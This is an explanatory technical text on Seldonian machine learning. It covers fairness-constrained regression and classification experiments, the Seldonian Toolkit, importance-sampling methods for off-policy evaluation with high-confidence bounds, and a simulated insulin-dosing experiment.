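The search also needs guidance when every solution it has tried looks likely to fail. The Hoeffding version of the 2019 algorithm gives each line a score to minimise. The score is the line's average squared error if the line is predicted to pass, and otherwise $b^2$ plus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds the limit. No squared error can be larger than $b^2$, so every line predicted to pass scores better than every line predicted to fail. Among lines predicted to fail, those closer to the limit score better.

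Nobody has a general rule for dividing the data. Using more of it to select the candidate improves the candidate but loosens the bound, because less is left for the safety test. Thomas and colleagues put 80 percent of the data into the safety test, while UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 60 percent and calls the figure arbitrary. *Advanced Topics* suggests treating the split as an optimal stopping problem, in which the search draws data from the safety set until further improvement in the candidate no longer justifies a looser bound.

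### How much data the résumé problem takes

Thomas and colleagues ran both versions of the regression algorithm on the invented population of job applicants, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a limit of 0.1 on discrimination. They varied the number of applicants from 100 to a million and averaged the results over 200 trials. For comparison, they ran ordinary least squares and a regression that penalized discrimination with a weight of $\lambda = 2$, 4 or 8.

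The Hoeffding version never returned a line that broke the limit, but it needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a line more often than not. The t version needed around 10,000, and its failure rate also stayed below 5 percent.

The size of the t bound explains much of the second figure. Of 10,000 applicants, 8,000 go into the safety test and make about 4,000 pairs. For a line that nearly meets the limit, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the bound adds about 0.04 to the measured discrimination. During candidate selection, the margin is about 0.06. The prediction formula includes a factor of 2, but it also counts all 8,000 safety records instead of the 4,000 pairs, so the margin less than doubles. This leaves room for about 0.04 of measured discrimination under the 0.1 limit. With fewer than about 3,500 applicants, the predicted margin alone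 is larger than the limit, and the search would predict that a line will pass only if it had a lucky sample.

The penalty methods always returned a line, however little data they had. With small data sets, the line often discriminated too much, even with the penalty weight that brought average discrimination down to about the limit.

Fairness also reduced accuracy, and more data cannot recover that loss. In this population, a line through the origin with slope $s$ has $d = 2(s-1)$ and an expected squared error of $3s^2 - 4s + 2$. The least-squares line has a slope of two-thirds and an error of 0.67. The slope must rise to 0.95 to bring discrimination down to 0.1, which raises the error to 0.91. An employer who sets this limit accepts an expected squared error at least a third larger than that of the least-squares line.

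### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues also used real records of 43,303 students in Brazil. They used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's grade point average, on a scale from 0 to 4, over the first three semesters of university. They asked for a difference of at most 0.05 between the average prediction errors for men and women, with $\delta = 0.05$. Each student's prediction came from an algorithm trained on all the other students' records.

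| Method | Difference in average error, women minus men |
|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | −0.26 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.01 |

The standard methods predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men. A penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ barely changed this. The same penalty did no harm inside a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, which also had to satisfy the constraint, so a user of the combined method can choose a poor weight and still be protected by the safety test. The stronger penalty brought the average within the limit of 0.05 by itself, but Thomas and colleagues judged from its error bars that it would exceed that limit more often than $\delta$ allows.

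The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, with slightly higher squared error than the standard methods. Those runs provide little evidence about the failure probability, because any two of the training sets share all but one student each, whereas $\delta$ concerns results across separately drawn data sets.

A second experiment on the same students tested the failure rate more directly. The algorithms now predicted whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under one of five definitions of fairness at a time. Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each amount of training data, each with a new training set, and checked the resulting classifiers on a larger set of other students. In the table, a positive prediction means a predicted average of 3.0 or more.

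| Definition | What the user limited |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The lower rate of positive predictions must be at least 80 percent of the higher one |
| Demographic parity | Rates of positive predictions may differ by at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rates may differ by at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates may differ by at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | The differences in false negative and false positive rates may add up to at most 0.35 |

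The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers violated their constraint in fewer than 5 percent of trials for every definition of fairness and every amount of data. Standard classifiers usually violated it, even with plenty of data. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods designed for fairness, each failed on at least one definition. With small training sets, they often failed even on definitions they were built to enforce.

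When the Seldonian classifiers had little data, this record came with low accuracy in some cases and frequent No Solution Found results. With enough data, their accuracy was close to that of the best alternatives, which were often unfair. The limits were also fairly loose. The equal opportunity constraint would allow a classifier to wrongly give a negative prediction to 30 percent of the strong male students and 50 percent of the strong female students.

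The comparison was somewhat unfair to Fairlearn because the version that Thomas and colleagues used had code for only two of the five definitions, so they had it enforce equalized odds in place of the other three. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* repeats the experiment with a newer version of Fairlearn, 50 trials for each amount of data, and a demographic parity limit relaxed from 0.15 to 0.2. The newer Fairlearn came close to the best accuracy with almost any amount of data, but it still violated constraints, especially disparate impact. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data but was the only method that satisfied every constraint at every sample size.

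### From a typed formula to a bound

The design so far requires a function $\hat g$ whose values average to $g$. Disparate impact has no such function, because it involves a ratio of two rates, and a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. To handle such cases, Stephen Giguere, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, proposed having the user type a formula made of simpler quantities, called *base variables*, each of which has an unbiased estimate. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each base variable and combines the intervals using the operations in the formula.

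*Advanced Topics* illustrates this with a limit on how far the mean squared errors for men and women may differ:

$$g(\theta) = |\text{MSE}_{\text{male}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{female}}| - 1$$

The algorithm turns the formula into a tree, with the two errors and the constant 1 at the ends of the branches. Suppose the safety data give an interval of 1.4 to 1.9 for men and 1.2 to 1.6 for women. The calculation then goes up the tree:

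1. The difference is at least 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2 and at most 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7.
2. Its absolute value lies between 0 and 0.7.
3. Subtracting 1 gives an interval for $g$ from −1 to −0.3.

The upper end of the interval is below zero, so the candidate passes. If both starting intervals contain the true values, the final one must contain $g(\theta)$. The algorithm therefore divides $\delta$ among the base variables, so that the chance that at least one of their intervals misses its true value is at most $\delta$.

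Ratios work the same way. If the rate of positive predictions is between 0.50 and 0.56 for men and between 0.44 and 0.50 for women, the ratio of women's rate to men's could be as low as 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79. The disparate impact test requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so the candidate fails, even though the midpoints of the two intervals give 0.89.

This flexibility requires more data, because the method allows for the worst value of every base variable at once. One example is the difference between two groups' average errors, where the groups are equally large and variable and $\delta = 0.05$. If the algorithm divides $\delta$ equally among the four upper and lower bounds, the margin is about 1.6 times as wide as when it bounds the paired differences directly, so it needs about 2.6 times as much data for the same precision.

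### The Seldonian Toolkit

Programmers can use this design through the Seldonian Toolkit, free software that Hoag, Kostas and colleagues described in *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023). It has two Python libraries and a graphical interface. The Engine library splits the data, selects a candidate and runs the safety test. The Experiments library repeats this procedure with different amounts of data and plots accuracy, how often the algorithm returns a solution, and how often the solution breaks a constraint. In the graphical interface, users assemble a constraint from blocks or start from one of five ready-made fairness definitions.

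Users of the Engine write a constraint as a line of text. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* gives this example of demographic parity, where PR is the rate of positive predictions:

`abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`

A formula can use arithmetic, minimum, maximum, absolute value and exponential functions, and measures such as false positive rates for particular groups. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *ParseTree* page, the Engine by default divides $\delta$ equally among the distinct base variables and doubles the predicted bounds during candidate selection. Developers can change these defaults and add their own base variables. The toolkit includes one that bounds the paired difference between errors for men and women, as in the 2019 grade experiment, and another that bounds the average of the largest tenth of squared errors.

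Hoag and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on invented house prices in two postal districts, with the constraint that predictions be about equally accurate in both. Ordinary linear regression always broke the constraint. The toolkit's models never did, but they had larger errors. The algorithm also returned no model until it had about 1,000 records.

Hoag and colleagues describe the Seldonian Toolkit's guarantees as provable and mention Hoeffding's inequality as one of the bounds that the safety test could use, but the toolkit's *Tutorial E* says that the software supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms. In June 2026, the toolkit's *Coming soon* page still listed Hoeffding's bound, which would allow true Seldonian algorithms, and an automatic way to choose the data split as features planned for spring 2023. Users who need a guarantee that doesn't assume normality would have to add a suitable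 bound themselves.

The toolkit works with models that have a fixed set of adjustable numbers, such as linear models and neural networks, but not with random forests or support vector machines, according to its home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*. It also accepts records of a policy in use, but policies are harder to test for safety. The algorithm can test a regression line or a classifier by comparing its predictions on past records with what happened. A new dosing policy would have led to different doses and different blood sugar readings, which the records do not contain, so the toolkit estimates the policy's results by importance sampling.

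## Estimating a new policy from old data

Suppose a patient took 4 units of insulin before lunch and a new dosing policy would have given 6. The records do not show how 6 units would have affected the patient's blood sugar that afternoon. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating one policy's expected return from records collected while another policy was in use.

One way to estimate how well a new policy would perform is to fit a model of the patient's metabolism to the records and run the policy in the model. The estimate is only as good as the model, and more data cannot correct a model of the wrong form. *Importance sampling* does not require a model. It uses only the recorded histories and gives more weight to those that the new policy would produce more often than the old policy.

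### Importance sampling

A history $h$ with $L$ steps is a sequence of states $s_t$ (the situation at each step), actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$. Its probability under a policy $\pi$ combines the policy's choices with the world's responses:

$$\Pr(h \mid \pi) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The factors written $p$ describe the patient, and nobody knows them. But they are the same whichever policy chooses the doses, so they cancel when we divide by the probability of the same history under the baseline policy $\pi_0$:

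$$w(h) = \frac{\Pr(h \mid \pi)}{\Pr(h \mid \pi_0)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This ratio is the *importance weight*. The estimate of the new policy's expected return is the average of weight times return over the $m$ recorded histories:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w(H_i)\,G(H_i)$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. To see why, take the expected value of one term when the baseline produces the history:

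$$\sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi_0)\,\frac{\Pr(h \mid \pi)}{\Pr(h \mid \pi_0)}\,G(h) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi)\,G(h) = \mathbb{E}[G(H) \mid \pi]$$

Suppose there is only one step, and the baseline picks each of two actions with probability 0.5. The first action always returns 0.8 and the second always returns 0.6, so the recorded average is 0.7. A new policy that picks the first action with probability 0.9 gives it a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and gives the second a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted returns are 1.44 and 0.12. They occur equally often, so their average is 0.78, which is what the new policy would earn on average.

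### What the baseline must have tried

The derivation works only if the baseline could have produced every history that the new policy could produce. This *support condition* requires $\pi_0(a \mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$. If an insulin pump always gives the same dose for the same reading, its records contain no evidence about other doses for that reading, so the condition fails for any policy that would give a different dose. The baseline must therefore have varied its choices at random.

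The calculation also needs the baseline's action probabilities. A program can record them, but a doctor does not write down how likely a different dose was. An analyst then has to estimate the probabilities, and any guarantee depends on that estimate. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the records do contain the probabilities, importance sampling remains unbiased even if the baseline used information that the new policy does not receive. For example, a lender's old policy might have used race or gender, which the law may now forbid.

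If the support condition fails, the estimate leaves out histories that the new policy can produce but the baseline cannot. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* shows that if returns are never negative, this can only make the estimate too low on average, so a lower confidence bound remains valid.

The proviso matters for constraints on harm. Under the insulin constraint, a bad day scores −1 and a good day scores 0. The missing histories would add 0 to the sum, as if they were all good days. A designer can prevent this by adding 1 to every score, so that a bad day scores 0 and a good day scores 1. The missing histories then count as bad days, and the resulting error makes the new policy look less safe than it is.

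### How the weights grow

Each step multiplies the weight by another ratio, so long histories have extreme weights. Take the same two policies, but with ten steps, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. Each step contributes 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, as it must be, but the average squared factor is

$$\tfrac12(1.8^2) + \tfrac12(0.2^2) = 1.64$$

After ten steps the mean squared weight is $1.64^{10}$, or about 141, and the largest weight is $1.8^{10}$, or about 357.

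A few histories therefore largely determine the estimate. The baseline picks the first action at all ten steps in one history out of 1,024, while the new policy does so in 35 percent of its histories. Only histories that contain the first action at least eight times have a weight above 1. They make up 5.5 percent of the baseline's histories and account for 93 percent of the total weight. A history with five of each action has a weight of 0.006, so it barely affects the estimate.

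Hoeffding's bound depends on the range of the values, which is now 357 instead of 1. For a margin of 0.05 at $\delta = 0.05$ it needs

$$m = \frac{357^2 \ln 20}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 76 \text{ million histories}$$

If the new policy had produced the histories, about 600 would be enough. A patient who produces one history a day would take about 200,000 years to produce 76 million.

The cost depends heavily on how far the new policy departs from the baseline:

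| New policy over ten steps | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Histories needed with Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the baseline | 1 | 1 | 600 |
| First action with probability 0.9 at three steps, baseline at the other seven | 5.8 | 4.4 | 20,000 |
| First action with probability 0.7 at every step | 29 | 4.4 | 500,000 |
| First action with probability 0.9 at every step | 357 | 141 | 76 million |

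Longer histories are an even bigger problem. Over twenty steps, the policy in the last row would have a largest weight of about 127,000 and would need about 10 trillion histories. Researchers call this the *curse of horizon*, where the horizon is the number of steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) stresses that the exponential term appears even when evaluating a single policy, before any search for a good one.

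### A bound for heavy-tailed weights

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh sought usable bounds from such data. They used mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 100,000 histories of up to 20 steps, the weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's bound depends on the largest possible value, even though no observed return came close to it.

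Thomas and colleagues noticed that a lower bound need not allow for it. If we replace every weighted return $X_i$ above some cap $c$ by $c$ itself, the true mean can only fall. A lower bound on the mean of the capped values is therefore also a lower bound on the mean of the original ones. The capped values lie between 0 and $c$, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies with $c$ as the range:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min(X_i, c) \;-\; \hat\sigma_c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}$$

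Here $\hat\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the capped values. The full theorem allows a different cap for each history, which is useful when several old policies produced the records.

A high cap makes the last term large, and a low cap throws away too much of the mean. The cap also has to be fixed independently of the data in the bound, so the algorithm chooses it on one-twentieth of the histories and computes the bound on the rest. In mountain car the best cap was around 100. The 95 percent lower bounds on the same data were:

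| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped bound | 0.154 |
| Anderson's bound, which depends on the largest value observed | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein, no cap | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Since the true value cannot be below 0, the last two are useless.

The cap helps most when the largest possible weights almost never occur. It would help little in the ten-step example, where one history in 1,024 has a weight of 357. Capping the weights at 100 could lower the mean by 0.25, five times the desired margin. Even without a cap, the empirical Bernstein bound needs at most about 530,000 histories in that example, compared with 76 million for Hoeffding's bound.

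Thomas and colleagues also tested the bound on simulated advertising, as in the dissertation's example, but with up to 20 advertisements to choose from for each visitor. The baseline earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and the new policy about 0.086. With 2 million histories from the baseline, the 95 percent lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. Another 3 million raised it to 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. The real website behind the simulator had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so a company of that size could collect 2 million histories within weeks, though a hospital could not.

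The user can also name a minimum return and use the formula to calculate the confidence that the new policy exceeds it. This lets a company see how likely a small loss is, as well as whether an improvement is certain enough. Thomas and colleagues plotted this confidence for every possible minimum.

### From evaluation to improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, from the same year, added a search for a new policy. It was an early example of *safe policy improvement*, which Thomas and colleagues later treated as a Seldonian problem whose only constraint is that the new policy must not be worse than the baseline.

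The algorithm uses a fifth of the histories to search for a policy and the rest for the safety test. The search ranks policies by *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of histories. This makes the estimates somewhat biased, but they usually vary much less.

Thomas and colleagues compared the capped bound with two approximate tests, Student's t and the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded data to see how much the average varies. They ran each on 100,000 samples from an invented distribution with a heavy upper tail. A 95 percent bound may fail 5 percent of the time. The capped bound never failed, so it was much more cautious than necessary. The t bound was too cautious with small samples, but its failure rate approached 5 percent as the samples grew. The bootstrap's failure rate stayed near 5 percent at every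 sample size.

The ten-step example shows why the t bound is cautious here. With 500 histories, there is a 61 percent chance that none has the weight of 357. In that case, if every return is 1, the estimate averages about 0.65 instead of 1, so a lower bound is safe. An upper bound from the same data could easily be too low, because the missing history would have raised both the average and the standard deviation. This is another reason to score good days and bound them from below instead of scoring harm and bounding it from above.

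To limit overfitting when there are few histories, the algorithm can mix the candidate with the baseline:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$$

It chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on most of the search data and checking the result on the rest. Mixing also keeps the weights small, but it makes the improvement smaller. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new policy in the ten-step example picks the first action with probability 0.7, and the table above shows that this cuts the histories needed from 76 million to 500,000.

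In mountain car, the version with the capped bound found improvements from 900 histories, or from 400 with mixing. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50. With 5,000 histories, all three tests led to an optimal policy. The advertising experiment used another company's records and up to about 3,000 histories, which was enough even for the capped bound. The algorithms returned a policy worse than the required minimum in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases in mountain car, and never in the advertising problem or a small grid world. The advertising results came from only ten trials, so they provide little evidence about whether the failure rate stays below 5 percent.

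Thomas and colleagues also repeated the procedure, using each accepted policy to collect the data for the next improvement. This reaches good policies sooner because the new data come from policies closer to the next candidate. With 200 histories in mountain car, one round of improvement gave a return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated rounds gave between 0.7 and 0.86. The guarantee covers each round separately, so the chance of at least one bad policy grows with the number of rounds. The version they recommended also reuses old safety data, which introduces some error. They judged that the capped bound was cautious enough to far outweigh this error but did not prove it.

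More than a decade later, the data requirement is still the main obstacle. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls high-confidence off-policy evaluation "relatively underdeveloped" and says that importance sampling bounds are often overly conservative. Researchers have made progress by improving the estimates, making extra assumptions about the problem, and proposing policies that are easier to certify.

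### Control variates

A *control variate* is a quantity with a known average that rises and falls with the quantity we want to estimate. Subtracting it and adding back its average removes much of the variation without changing the expected value. Importance weights are natural candidates because their average is always 1.

In the one-step example, the weighted returns were 1.44 and 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.66. Suppose a rough model predicts a return of 0.7 whichever action the policy takes. We can start from 0.7 and apply the weight only to the model's error:

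$$0.7 + w\,(G - 0.7)$$

This gives 0.7 + 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.88 for the first action and 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.68 for the second. The average is still 0.78, but the standard deviation is now 0.10. A bound whose width depends on the standard deviation, such as the t bound, therefore needs only about 1/44 as much data for the same margin. The estimate is still unbiased, even though the model was wrong about both actions.

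*Doubly robust* estimators extend this to sequences. They use a model's prediction $q(s,a)$ of the return still to come after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The estimate starts from the model's prediction for the first step and adds a weighted correction at every later point where the rewards and the next prediction disagree with it:

$$q(S_1, A'_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{t-1}\, w_t\,\big(R_t + \gamma\, q(S_{t+1}, A'_{t+1}) - q(S_t, A_t)\big)$$

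Here $w_t$ is the weight of the first $t$ actions, $A'$ is an action drawn from the new policy, and $q$ is zero after the last step. If the model is good, the large weights multiply small errors. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) developed an estimator in this family and reported mean squared errors often orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods.

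A smaller average error does not by itself give a guarantee. The capped bound requires values that are never below zero, and the corrections can be negative, so a designer cannot apply the bound to them directly. Models can also supply extra data. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to compute confidence intervals from real and synthetic histories together.

### Shortening the product

The weight of a whole history includes actions taken after a given reward, which could not have affected it. For example, the dose at dinner has no influence on blood sugar at lunch. *Per-decision* importance sampling therefore weights each reward only by the actions up to that point. In the ten-step example, this reduces the mean squared weight for the reward at step 3 from 141 to 4.4. For the reward at step 10 it stays at 141, because all ten actions still count.

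A more radical change ignores how the policy reached a state. It weights each reward by how often the new policy would visit that state and take that action, divided by how often the baseline did. *SOPE* (Yuan, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with two rooms joined by a door. Two policies may cross the first room differently, but both must go through the door. After that, the route no longer matters, so there is no reason to multiply the rewards in the second room by the weights from the first.

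An algorithm can weight old data by the ratio of how often the new policy would visit each state to how often the old policy did. This requires the *Markov property*, which means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the smallest achievable variance then grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially. But the new policy's visit frequencies are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate the ratio. If it uses the wrong kind of function to do so, the result can be biased by any amount, even with infinite data.

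Yuan and colleagues combine the two approaches. For a reward at step $t$, their estimator uses the visit ratio from $n$ steps earlier and multiplies it by the ratios for the last $n$ actions only:

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s_{t-n}, a_{t-n})}{d^{\pi_0}(s_{t-n}, a_{t-n})}\;\prod_{j=t-n+1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_0(a_j \mid s_j)}$$

Here $d$ is how often a policy visits a state and takes an action there. Setting $n = 0$ gives the per-state method, and setting $n$ to the full horizon gives per-decision importance sampling. Larger values of $n$ reduce the bias but increase the variance.

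They tested this on a small graph problem, with a baseline that chose one action half the time and a new policy that chose it 90 percent of the time, and on a simplified mountain car with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. In both, the mean squared error was lowest at an intermediate $n$, but they had no method for choosing $n$ from the data. They say high-confidence methods may be more appropriate in medicine and other safety-critical work. A Seldonian safety test needs a limit on the error, which an estimated visit ratio with unknown bias does not provide.

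### More than the average

A policy can have a good average return and still produce some terrible days. Chandak and colleagues extended importance sampling from the mean to the whole distribution of returns. For any value $\nu$, they estimate the probability that the new policy's return is at or below $\nu$ by adding up the weights of the recorded histories that fall there:

$$\hat F(\nu) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w(H_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{G(H_i) \le \nu\}$$

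The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each such probability is an average, so the capped bound and similar tools apply to it. The algorithm computes bounds at chosen points, dividing $\delta$ among those points. It fills in the bounds between them using the fact that the true curve never falls as $\nu$ increases. This gives a band that contains the entire curve with probability at least $1-\delta$.

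Bounds on other quantities follow from the band. Suppose its upper edge is 0.08 at a return of 0.3. Then at most 8 percent of histories have returns of 0.3 or less, so the tenth percentile must be higher than 0.3. The same band also bounds the mean, the variance, the median and the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of histories. Because these bounds all come from one band, they hold simultaneously, and a user can check any number of them without raising the probability that any fails above $\delta$.

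Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a type 1 diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a grid world. Its bounds on the mean were competitive with the 2015 bound designed for the mean, and its bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data that an earlier specialised method did. Bounding quantities that depend on rare outcomes, such as conditional value at risk, took more data than bounding the median. A bootstrap version gave much tighter intervals, but without a guarantee. The weights are still products over the whole history, so the exponential growth remains, and they note that it may be unavoidable where the Markov property fails. They left using these bounds to search for better policies to future work.

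### Testing several policies and changing less

The 2015 improvement algorithm tests only one candidate policy, which it chooses using a fifth of the data. If it chooses badly, it returns No Solution Found even when better policies exist. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) test several candidates at once for simple policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff.

Dividing $\delta$ equally among the candidates would make the bounds wider than necessary. Two nearby cutoffs treat almost the same people, so their estimates tend to err together, and testing both requires only slightly wider bounds than testing one. The algorithm measures these correlations and widens the bounds only as much as they require. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds cutoffs with larger estimated gains as long as it predicts that all of them will still pass. It also uses doubly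 robust estimates and directly bounds the difference between the new policy and the baseline. The 2015 algorithm instead compares the new policy with a fixed number for the baseline's return, and in practice that number is itself an estimate.

On two simulated populations, with an error limit of 5 percent, the new method and its single-candidate version certified improvements more than twice as often as the 2015 algorithm with the t bound. On data from a French trial of job counselling programmes, with age as the score, they certified improvements about 50 percent more often than the 2015 algorithm. On a third simulated population, where no change could help, picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain made things worse more than 80 percent of the time. All the methods with a safety test stayed within their error limits there.

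Cho and colleagues also report that the 2015 algorithm with a finite-sample guarantee found no improvements, although at least half the cutoffs were better than the baseline. But they used a Hoeffding bound instead of Thomas and colleagues' capped bound, so this result understates what the original algorithm could do. The guarantee for Cho and colleagues' own method holds only as the amount of data grows without limit, which makes the method quasi-Seldonian.

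*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the candidate policy easier to certify. Its algorithm first finds the policy that looks best, along with others that the data cannot clearly distinguish from it. Where these policies disagree about whether to treat a person, the evidence is weak, and the algorithm may abstain, leaving the decision to the baseline policy. The new policy therefore departs from the baseline mainly where the data support a change, which makes the comparison between them less noisy. A bonus for abstaining controls how often the algorithm does so. The algorithm tries several bonuses in increasing order, tests each resulting policy on separate data, with a share of $\delta$ allotted to each test, and returns the first policy that passes.

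In simulations with more than 2,000 repetitions, the error rate stayed at or below the 5 percent limit. With 1,000 or more records, the method found improvements more often than the 2015 algorithms did, and its improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer records, it did worse than simply testing the policy that looked best.

Both methods handle one yes-or-no decision per person, so they don't multiply many weights together. Changing less of the baseline policy should help even more over a sequence of decisions, because each step left to the baseline multiplies the weight by exactly 1. In the ten-step example, changing the policy at three steps instead of ten reduces the number of histories required from 76 million to 20,000. Baseline bootstrapping, a method for sequences of decisions, also follows the baseline where there are too few records.

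## The insulin-dosing experiment

The main demonstration of Seldonian reinforcement learning adjusts insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The first version is in Thomas and colleagues' 2017 preprint, and a revised and much larger one is in the supplement to the 2019 *Science* paper. A day of treatment involves several doses, so importance sampling would normally multiply several ratios for each day. The experiment avoids this by choosing the dose calculator's settings each morning and keeping them until midnight, so that the whole day counts as a single decision.

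### The simulated patient

The patient is adult#003, one of ten adults in the type 1 diabetes metabolic simulator (T1DMS). The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of diabetes treatments. Each day the patient eats three meals of random size at random times. A background supply of insulin stays constant, and before each meal a *bolus calculator*, such as the software in an insulin pump, works out an extra dose:

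$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood glucose} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate in meal}}{CR}$$

Blood glucose is measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the target is 108. $CR$ is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and $CF$ is the drop in blood glucose that one unit should produce. Suppose the patient's glucose is 158 and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With $CR = 10$ and $CF = 12.5$, the dose is (158 − 108)/12.5 + 60/10 = 10 units. With $CR = 8.5$ and $CF = 10$, it is about 12 units.

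For adult#003, the first pair of settings is close to the best possible, and the second often causes hypoglycaemia. A few days of readings would not reveal this, because results vary much more from day to day than they differ on average between the two pairs.

Doctors usually start from an educated guess at the two numbers and adjust it at follow-up visits every three to six months. Bastani (2014), in *Model-Free Intelligent Diabetes Management Using Machine Learning*, studied using reinforcement learning to tune the numbers from a patient's own records. Thomas and colleagues adopted Bastani's dose formula, meal pattern and scoring of days. Bastani's policy added random noise to each dose, but in their design a physician sets a range for each number and the patient uses a randomly drawn pair each day. The physician can therefore see in advance which settings might be used.

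For adult#003, the baseline policy draws a pair of values uniformly at random each day, with $CR$ between 8.5 and 11 and $CF$ between 10 and 15. These draws supply the variation that importance sampling needs.

### Two scores for each day

The return penalises every minute that blood glucose is away from 108. If $g_t$ is the reading $t$ minutes after midnight, the return for a day is

$$r(h) = -\frac{1}{1441}\sum_{t=0}^{1440}\begin{cases}(g_t-108)^2/1623 & \text{if } g_t < 108\\ (g_t-108)^2/3246 & \text{if } g_t \ge 108\end{cases}$$

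A reading below the target incurs twice the penalty of one the same distance above it. The algorithm's objective is to maximize the average return.

The constraint uses a second score, $r_1$, which is the same as the first score for readings below 108 and zero for readings above. Thomas and colleagues call its average the prevalence of low blood glucose. A new policy is unacceptable if its average $r_1$ is lower than the baseline's. The probability of returning an unacceptable policy must be at most $\delta = 0.05$.

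The score $r_1$ penalises readings below 108, although hypoglycaemia begins at 70. The penalty is only 0.04 at a reading of 100 but 1.4 at 60. In principle, a policy could satisfy the constraint while slightly increasing the time spent below 70, if it also made milder dips less common. However, $r_1$ is nonzero on many more days than a count of hypoglycaemic minutes would be, which makes differences easier to detect.

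### Testing every candidate

The algorithm chooses among 27 smaller rectangles inside the physician's range. Each covers a quarter of that range's area, but their shapes differ, so some narrow $CR$ more and others narrow $CF$ more. Each rectangle defines a policy that draws a pair of settings from it every morning and uses them all day. A doctor can read the result easily because it is a narrower range.

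The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute an upper t bound on the baseline's average $r_1$ from all the recorded days.
2. Compute a lower t bound on each rectangle's average $r_1$.
3. Keep the rectangles whose lower bound is at least as high as the baseline's upper bound.
4. Return the one with the highest estimated return. If no rectangle remains, return No Solution Found.

Unlike the regression algorithm, this one does not split the data, because the rectangles do not depend on the data and there are few enough to test them all. With $l$ candidates there are $l+1$ bounds, including the baseline's, and each may fail with probability $\delta/(l+1)$, here 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. By the union bound, all 28 hold with probability about 95 percent, even though they are computed from the same days. The last step can therefore reuse the data to choose among the rectangles that passed.

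This example uses invented numbers to show how the test depends on the amount of data. Suppose the baseline's daily $r_1$ averages −0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and one rectangle's averages −0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Days recorded | Days inside the rectangle | Baseline's upper bound | Rectangle's lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 22 | −0.025 | −0.034 | Fails |
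| 180 | 45 | −0.032 | −0.029 | Passes |

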